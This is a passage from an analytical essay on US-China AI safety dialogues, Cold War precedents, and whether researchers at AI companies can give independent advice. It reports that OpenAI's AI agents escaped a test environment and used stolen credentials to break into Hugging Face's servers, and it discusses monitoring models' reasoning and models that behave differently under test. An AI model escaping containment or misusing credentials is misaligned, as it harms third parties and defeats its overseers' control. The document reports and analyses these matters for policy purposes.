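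Her argument closely resembles the Cold War theory of strategic stability, including its concern about false alarms. Defence officials already think in these terms, so they may accept her argument more easily than a warning about machines that escape human control. Acting on it would also require less of them, because a government can agree to answer the telephone without limiting what its companies build.

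Security specialists have another advantage on military questions. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries break nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps and look for the danger AI would add at each one. Retired officers can help because they know how commanders make decisions. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on narrower limits.

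But security specialists may not be able to tell whether a proposed limit is technically possible. If one side offers to prove that a model has passed a safety test, somebody has to know whether cheating was possible, and most retired officers would not. The American arms control community of the 1960s included both physicists and strategists. The two AI dialogues divide this expertise between them, so it is important that their members talk to one another. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four IDAIS statements, so at least one experienced diplomat has been closely involved with the scientists.

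### Guidance for organisers and the risks of talking

On 31 October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published advice on how to run such dialogues. IDAIS gives the same date for its first meeting. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) based the advice, *International AI safety dialogues*, on the history of Pugwash, handbooks for unofficial diplomacy and their own experience. Fynn Heide was the press contact for the IDAIS meeting and later became executive director of the Safe AI Forum, so IDAIS was directly connected to the advice.

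Many of the recommendations are lessons from Pugwash. Organisers should take money only from sources without strong political associations, because Cyrus Eaton's money damaged the conferences' reputation in the United States. They should promise not to reveal who said what, arrange meals and excursions, and form small working groups when the main discussion gets stuck. They should treat the meeting as a joint search for the truth, since people who think they are negotiating tend to defend fixed positions. Glossaries can help because some AI safety terms differ subtly in meaning between English and Chinese.

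Participants should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have. If a researcher speaks in favour of caution and their company then releases a risky model, the other participants may feel deceived unless they already understood that the researcher could not have stopped the release.

Guest and his co-authors named three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

1. **It could encourage a race.** To explain why advanced AI is dangerous, a speaker has to explain how powerful it may become. Some listeners may decide that their own country needs it first.
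2. **It could discredit the participants.** Critics may accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. In the 1960s, the Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.
3. **It could spread technical knowledge.** Researchers who discuss how to make a system safe may reveal how to make it more capable. This could speed up progress, put dangerous methods in more hands, and make employers reluctant to let their staff attend.

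The last risk makes some of the other advice hard to follow. Guest and colleagues wanted technical discussions because scientists can often find a right answer together, and this builds trust. But they also advised organisers to keep the conversation conceptual and discourage people from sharing technical details. A discussion general enough to be harmless may not settle much. Soviet and American physicists had less trouble because they could argue that decoys could defeat a missile defence without explaining how to build a better missile.

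They also suggested spending little time on military uses of AI, since national security encourages people to think about winning. This may well have made the scientists' meetings friendlier. But the two countries' leaders have since found it easiest to agree on military AI, which the Brookings-Tsinghua group discussed.

### Pugwash's own work on AI

Pugwash has taken up AI mainly in connection with nuclear weapons. It held a workshop on the two technologies in Rome and helped organise an assembly of Nobel laureates, which met at the Vatican in July 2026 and issued a Rome Declaration.

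A public declaration by famous scientists resembles the Russell-Einstein Manifesto more than the private conferences that followed it. It can draw attention to a danger and make that danger awkward for governments to ignore, as protest did for nuclear testing, but it is less suited to finding out what Beijing or Washington would accept. The assembly could reinforce the principle that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but could not have produced it, because the leaders of the United States and China had agreed to it 20 months earlier.

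### Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Competition over AI remained intense after Donald Trump returned to office, but Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments.

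The China-US dialogue on AI held its first session in September, as part of wider trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the talks to propose a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but left American controls on chip exports out of the discussion.

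Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also used different names for the subject. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference is minor, but it suggests why the Brookings-Tsinghua group thought terminology deserved three reports.

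On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. IDAIS and Pugwash would presumably both welcome this agreement, but its scope is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to launching a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow an autonomous weapon to choose its own targets once a human had approved the operation.

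AsiaOne does not mention whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

By late 2026 the two governments had a dialogue, an agreement to create an incident channel and a general principle about military decisions. These steps could matter in a crisis, but they do not limit what either country's companies may develop. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

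### Did the unofficial meetings contribute?

Some of what the governments agreed resembles what the unofficial groups had proposed.

| Unofficial proposal | Official step | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (Venice statement, 2024), and better communication about major incidents (Xiao, 2026) | Agreement on an incident channel, September 2026 | Rival governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so the idea was familiar |
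| Extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems (Sun, 2026) | Agreement on military decisions, November 2026 | Diplomats had discussed human control of weapons for more than a decade |
| Compulsory tests before release (Venice, 2024, and Shanghai, 2025) | Expected exchange of testing practice | The governments would share methods without requiring companies to use them |
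| Red lines and an international body to supervise AI safety (Beijing and Venice, 2024) | No agreement | Trump opposes global regulation |

The official agenda most resembles the scientists' proposals on modest measures that many people had suggested, and least on the demands that were distinctive to the scientists. If IDAIS had been the main influence, we would expect at least some official discussion of red lines for developers. The agenda looks more like the one Xiao and Sun wanted. Their dialogue began five years before Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons, so it had time to contribute, but security specialists in both capitals could easily have reached the same ideas independently.

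Sun claims only that such meetings keep communication going and build agreement among experts "that can eventually support official talks". Xiao says they continued quietly while other channels between the two countries weakened. This would be useful even if officials never used an idea from the meetings, because it meant that each country had people who already knew their counterparts when official talks resumed.

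The governments also had other reasons to talk. Chinese AI models had nearly caught up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were about 15% behind on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in early October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Soviet Union likewise became more willing to negotiate over missiles once it had nearly caught up. With AI, though, the change may have mattered more to the United States, which could no longer assume that only its own companies would build dangerous systems. Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that alone would give an American official reason to want an alert system.

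Historians of the ABM Treaty can name a Soviet scientist who changed his mind and another participant who later joined the official delegation. Comparable evidence for AI might be an official who said that a dialogue had changed government policy, or a proposal that moved from a private meeting into an official draft. The organisers' accounts contain nothing of this kind. This does not show that the AI dialogues failed, because much of the evidence for Pugwash appeared only decades later. For now, the case for their influence rests on the order of events and a few similar ideas.

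### Access to leaders in Beijing and Washington

Soviet academicians had influence because some of them knew the decision-makers. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections than their American counterparts, and compared this with Pugwash. They noted that China's central government and the city of Beijing fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops its own advanced models. The academy was the Chinese partner for the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Its chairman and director signed the Beijing statement. Two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement.

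The Chinese participants in these dialogues can probably get a proposal to a ministry. It is less clear that they can get it to Xi, or that he would listen if his security officials disagreed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed in October 2026 that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top" in China. This suggests that Chinese experts have limited influence until the leadership decides to engage. Soviet scientists faced the same difficulty over missile defence.

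Close connections also have drawbacks. A Chinese scientist at a government-funded institute may not be free to say things its funders would dislike, and Western colleagues may wonder whether the scientist's opinions are personal or official.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous Western participants, work at Canadian universities. Many others are academics or staff of non-profit organisations, and none of the signatories is comparable to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. The US Treasury Secretary has led the talks with China, and the president has said he is reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead. The scientists would have to persuade people who see AI largely as economic competition.

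American officials have also shown limited interest in wider international discussions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that a senior adviser from the White House science office represented the United States at a meeting on AI governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026 and emphasised adoption and economic growth. The scientists may still have influence through private conversations, but their access to senior officials seems weaker in the United States than in China.

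They may have more room in narrow technical work. At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries exchange methods for testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and for confining models securely during experiments. Both governments could do this without promising to restrain their companies. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought AI was not yet suitable for arms control, because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need. Even if he is right, scientists could help supply that data, as seismologists did before governments could agree on how to monitor nuclear tests.

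### Whether governments can act without the companies

The missile defences that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit belonged to their own armed forces. A treaty based on the Venice recommendations would mostly apply to private companies, which own the models and employ many of the people who understand them.

The companies have no legal veto, and governments already restrict the industry when they consider it important enough. The American chip maker Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H200 chip to China and may not sell its more advanced chips there. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. The government imposed these rules even though they cost American companies business. A government could also require safety cases by law.

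The difficulty is partly political. Export controls hurt China as well as American companies, so an American president can present them as a way to beat a rival. A limit on American models would slow the leading companies for the sake of an agreement with that rival, and the companies would have a strong argument against it if they doubted that China would comply. The government would also need the companies' technical help to set sensible thresholds and check whether Chinese developers were respecting them.

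Chinese companies have been represented by more senior people at the scientists' meetings than American companies have. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a co-founder of StepFun signed the Shanghai one. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but no chief executive of a leading American AI company has signed any of the four statements. A signature does not commit a company to anything, but a chief executive can order changes that a researcher can only recommend.

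Even the incident channel depends on the companies. If a model causes harm or escapes its developer's control, the developer will probably know before any official does. The government can only warn the other side about incidents it knows about, so the channel will do little good unless companies report them quickly, either because the law requires it or because they think it is in their interest.

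## Can researchers employed by AI companies give independent advice?

The most common objection to treating the Cold War scientists as a model is that governments owned the nuclear weapons Hans Bethe and Jerome Wiesner gave advice about, whereas private companies own the most capable AI models. When Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a test ban, they were advising someone who could order the tests to stop. An AI researcher who asks Congress to restrict advanced models may be asking it to reduce her employer's income and the value of her own shares.

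An independent adviser needs to judge honestly, whatever her employer would prefer, and be free to share her judgment with outsiders. Recent evidence gives more reason to doubt company researchers' freedom to speak than their honesty.

### How the two groups compare

The table describes typical American cases. But some nuclear advisers worked for weapons laboratories or companies, and some AI researchers split their time between a company and a university.

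| | Cold War nuclear advisers | Researchers at frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Usually a university, laboratory or research institute, with consulting fees from the government and sometimes from contractors | The company, in salary and often in shares |
| Who owns the confidential knowledge | The government, which protects it through secrecy laws | The company, which protects it through contracts and trade secret law |
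| Who can dismiss them | Officials can end the advisory role or withdraw a security clearance, but most advisers keep their main job | The company, which ends their income and their access together |
| What they gain from expansion | Research money, consulting work and status | Research money, status and more valuable shares |
| Who must agree to a limit | The governments that own the weapons | Governments, which also need technical help from the companies |

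The most important difference is probably who can dismiss the expert. When the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, he lost his influence in Washington but remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study for another twelve years. Bethe always had his professorship at Cornell. An AI company can take away a researcher's salary, colleagues and access to its models at once.

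Oppenheimer also had a hearing, with lawyers, and the commission published the transcript. The hearing was unfair, and the US Energy Department vacated the decision for that reason in 2022. But historians could find the hearing's flaws because the government had put its reasons on record. A private employer doesn't have to publish such a record, and in nearly every American state it can dismiss most employees without giving a reason.

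A physicist who revealed a bomb design could go to prison, whereas an AI researcher who reveals how a model works more often risks being fired or sued. But the president could always ask to see the nuclear secrets, while a company can keep its trade secrets from the government itself, so officials may not know which questions to ask.

### Commercial ties in the Cold War

Commercial interests were involved in Cold War weapons work too, so it would be wrong to contrast disinterested physicists with AI researchers who work for money. Companies built much of the American arsenal under contract. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, was the main contractor for the missile defences that Bethe and Garwin examined, and one of its subsidiaries managed the Sandia weapons laboratory. Some leading advisers also did private defence work, which Benjamin Wilson emphasises in his disputed history.

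The commercial stake was usually smaller during the Cold War, though. If Nixon had cancelled his missile defence system, AT&T would have lost a contract but kept its telephone network. A strict limit on advanced AI would affect most of what OpenAI or Anthropic sells and reduce the wealth of nearly everyone who works there.

Ownership of the technology is another difference between the two cases. Western Electric could lobby for missile defence, but it couldn't deploy the system or decide which officials saw the designs. An AI company decides what to build, when to release it and, unless a law requires otherwise, what to tell the government. The nuclear scientists had a conflict of interest, but they were advising the technology's owner, whereas AI company researchers work for the owner and have to advise someone else.

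### Research inside companies and employees' shares

Independent experts cannot easily study the systems that company researchers work on. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, although universities still produced the most highly cited research. Academics can study published methods and released models, but they usually need a company's permission to see an advanced model during training or before release.

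Shares have also made employees rich. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. Nobody has shown how much such holdings affect researchers' opinions about regulation, but there is some evidence that they don't determine those opinions. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The signatories may have thought a slower pace would cost them little, but they can't have expected to profit from it.

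Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism from former employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns.

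The next month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked OpenAI to show that it was not silencing staff, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). His letter also cited reports that the company had rushed safety testing of a new model despite employees' objections to the timetable. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

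### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws for private employees protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but an AI researcher may be concerned about something dangerous that is still legal. Federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. A physicist at a government laboratory may therefore have clearer protection than an AI researcher who reports a comparable danger at a company.

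California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was meant to fill part of this gap. It protects disclosures about dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law covers. The protection applies to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across the same danger while making a model faster might not qualify.

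A federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025 would use the broader "substantial and specific danger" standard for AI workers and prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the best chance for Grassley's bill to reach a vote.

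Even under a good law, a dismissed employee's case can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her former colleagues cannot tell which account is true, and may keep quiet about their own concerns in case she was dismissed for raising hers.

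These laws also give less protection to a researcher who talks to an outside evaluator. California protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A private non-profit that tests AI models is none of these, even if the company invited it to do the testing.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The most important recent case of this kind of contact began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records and published a report in late August.

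On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quote the social media posts in which they described their dismissals. The table combines these accounts.

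| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. He says managers told him this orally and gave no details. | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed. |
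| Wang | She accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |

Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to follow what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning. In September the news site The Information had reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made this harder. All three denied leaking the story and said it had damaged their efforts to reach an agreement.

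OpenAI, however, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company did not publish the specific violations.

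Later in October, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging service Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) added that the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

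The disappearing messages make the dispute hard to settle. People who handle valuable secrets should expect such messages to make their employer suspicious, but many people use the setting to keep ordinary conversations private. OpenAI had a normal business reason to dismiss the researchers if they passed on model designs, but if they didn't, it dismissed people doing work it had publicly promised to expand.

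Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that they acted within the company's working norms "of the time", and that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along. They may have broken a written rule that managers had previously ignored. That would support OpenAI's claim about its policies and explain why the three were so surprised.

The case can deter employees from talking to evaluators even if the dismissals were justified. METR's staff could read OpenAI's records, but an outsider may need an employee to explain what a record means or point out that an important one is missing. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong may answer each question as narrowly as possible. The evaluator would then learn less about the company and might never find out. Korbak and his colleagues therefore asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with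 outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is true.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, why sharing it was grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Such a broad promise would be hard for any company to make, because some safety information would also help a competitor or a thief.

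### Anthropic's draft bill

Lawmakers hear from the companies directly as well as from their researchers. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it was a legal version of proposals the company had been making publicly since June.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have outside evaluators examine AI companies and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. After an assessment, they would have 72 hours to report to the department any foreseeable, imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or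 cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or by evading its developer's control. The government could block a model only if the model posed such a risk.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would require the government to prove imminent danger in court. Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

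In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety, and feared that Congress would pass the weak bill and then lose interest in a stronger one. He noted that Anthropic had for years justified building advanced AI partly by saying that a leading company would be heard in Washington and could argue there for adequate regulation.

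The text does not prove that commercial motives shaped it. Its damage thresholds resemble those in California's law, and a company that wanted strict rules might still propose mild ones if it thought stricter ones could not pass. Anthropic is also not alone in proposing to override state law. Senate negotiators included this in a draft that would also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

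But the critics had a good point about the word "imminent". If an evaluator concluded that a model would probably help someone make a biological weapon within a year or two, a court could reasonably find the danger serious but not imminent. The provision on payment is also weaker than it looks, because even if the fee does not depend on the result, a company that chooses its next evaluator can pick one with a reputation for leniency.

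A company's bill represents the company, which is a problem for anyone who wants its researchers' advice. Some of Anthropic's researchers may have thought the draft too weak or too strict, but members of Congress could not learn this from a confidential document that the company supplied. In 1969, by contrast, senators could hear the Pentagon argue for missile defence and then hear Bethe criticise parts of it.

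### The subpoena dispute and the Paris Call

Companies can also put pressure on outsiders who advise lawmakers. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that the nonprofit, Encode, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand Calvin's private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's opposition to the company's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, criticised the demands on social media, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". His post shows that an employee can criticise a company in public, but may fear the consequences.

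In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an international declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

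No missile manufacturer signed the ABM Treaty, but there are practical reasons to include AI companies in an agreement on AI, since they would have to carry out the tests and send the alerts. However, a company that signs an agreement has an interest in its terms, so the company's researchers are in an awkward position if officials ask them whether those terms are strict enough. They are closer to the technical staff of a negotiating delegation than to the scientists at Pugwash, who attended as individuals.

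### What insiders know

Company researchers' advice still has value, because they often know the most about a danger and learn of it first. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. Constantin attributes this account to the lawmakers' October letter, which relied on New York Times reporting.

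If the account is accurate, the employees gave good advice that conflicted with their employer's schedule. An academic could have warned in general terms that AI agents need monitoring, but could hardly have known that OpenAI's monitoring of these models was inadequate. The advice failed because it went no further than the executives. Casar's colleagues complained that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August.

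Researchers from competing companies can also agree on a danger and publish a warning about it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a joint position paper that called the ability to monitor models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI later hired all three despite their record of public warnings. The company scientists in Haas's ozone example showed similar independence.

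Companies sometimes publish damaging evidence themselves. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and let METR and Redwood Research examine its records. Their report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. In October OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. This advertised the new monitors, but it also implied that better monitoring could have given the company time to prevent the attack.

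Such disclosures deserve some credit, although OpenAI might have struggled to keep a break-in at another company secret. It also chose what to release. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not provided the activity logs members of Congress requested, and that the investigation was too limited. A company that publishes one embarrassing incident may be withholding other evidence, and readers cannot estimate how much from what it publishes.

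Former employees can draw on some inside knowledge without answering to the company's management. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack attracted lawmakers' attention with warnings about AI. But AI changes so quickly that a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may still apply.

### What access outside evaluators need

Academics and independent evaluators can judge a company's claims without depending on it for a career, but only if they have enough information. The METR and Redwood investigation shows what outsiders can find and how easily they can run short of time or access. Its report described the inquiry as "brief". Casar pointed out to OpenAI that METR also listed as an open question whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern. An evaluator invited to study one incident may not get the records needed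 to answer that question.

On 12 September Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access. Korbak and his colleagues described the commitment as ongoing, "employee-like access", and urged OpenAI to keep it. Ongoing access would be an improvement, because evaluators could examine unreleased models and notice problems before they caused incidents. But the company could still withdraw it. METR declined to comment on the three dismissals. It may have had several reasons, but any group in its position has to consider that a public quarrel could end its access.

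Evaluators working inside the company would therefore still need to see the models before release, the logs of what AI agents did, and the results of tests that went badly. They would also need to choose their own questions, interview staff without a manager present, and publish their conclusions after removing details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Someone other than the company should choose the evaluator and decide whether to renew the appointment.

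Nuclear power is a more useful precedent here than nuclear weapons because power companies own most American reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at the plants and moves them after several years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. The industry pays most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but a plant's owner can't choose its inspector or refuse to pay after a bad report. AI companies could fund evaluators on the same terms, so that no evaluator would depend on a single customer.

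Reactor inspectors have established standards to apply, but evaluators of AI models are still working out which tests to trust, so they will need help from company researchers. Federal law prohibits nuclear companies from punishing workers who report safety violations to the commission. An AI researcher in Korbak's position would need similar protection for answering an authorised evaluator's questions, and written rules about which secrets the evaluator may see.

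## Do AI researchers agree on what governments should do?

Even if every company researcher could speak freely, governments might hear dozens of incompatible recommendations. Haas defines an epistemic community as a group whose members share expertise, beliefs about causes, and a policy aim. AI researchers clearly share some worries about their technology, but it is less clear that they agree on what makes it dangerous or on what a law or treaty should forbid.

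### What surveys of AI researchers found

Opinion among AI researchers seems to have moved towards slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Three years earlier, researchers were almost evenly split. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 38% chose a faster pace and 27% chose no change.

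Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. "Slowing or stopping" also covers very different policies, from a few months' delay between releases to a permanent ban.

Most researchers invited to take such surveys don't respond. About 15% took part in 2023. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2024 survey on whether machines could have experiences, had a response rate of only 6.2% among the AI researchers invited. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

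This kind of self-selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, at 50.5% on average. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a very similar question in the 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2%. More than two years of AI progress and some changes in wording probably explain part of the gap.

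The researchers' median answer was 5%, lower than the mean because a minority gave very high figures. Neither number implies a particular policy. One researcher may think a 5% chance of extinction justifies a ban, while another who gives the same answer may regard the figure as a guess and a poor basis for legislation.

AI researchers were more optimistic in a University College London survey. Of the 4,260 respondents, who answered in the summer of 2024, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked respondents an open question about their worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded that the answers were very different from the headlines about human extinction.

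Critics of the 2023 survey made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction gave a speculative danger too much prominence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers replied that they had asked about extinction in four ways and received similar answers. Both sides can be right, because researchers may not mention extinction when asked what worries them about AI, yet still give a sensible estimate of its probability when asked for one.

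Few surveys have asked about particular laws. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. They were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more open about their work. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at frontier AI companies. The sample is too small to measure opinion across the field, but the interviews suggest that disagreement about policy partly reflects disagreement about what AI will soon be able to do.

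AI researchers agree most clearly that safety research should have a higher priority. About 70% of survey respondents thought so in 2023, which TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, overstates as "they all agree". Researchers can support this without asking anybody to give up a product, and some of them would receive the funding. Wilson says more research was also the one recommendation that Cold War advisers always made.

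### What people signed between 2023 and 2026

Public statements show a similar pattern. The table compares five of them, only some of which AI researchers dominated.

| Date | What the signatories agreed on | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
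| October 2025 | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities |
| July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies |
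| October 2026 | Developers should keep models capable of hacking off the internet by default, and report containment failures to a new international body | 420 scientists, mostly academics in AI and computer security |
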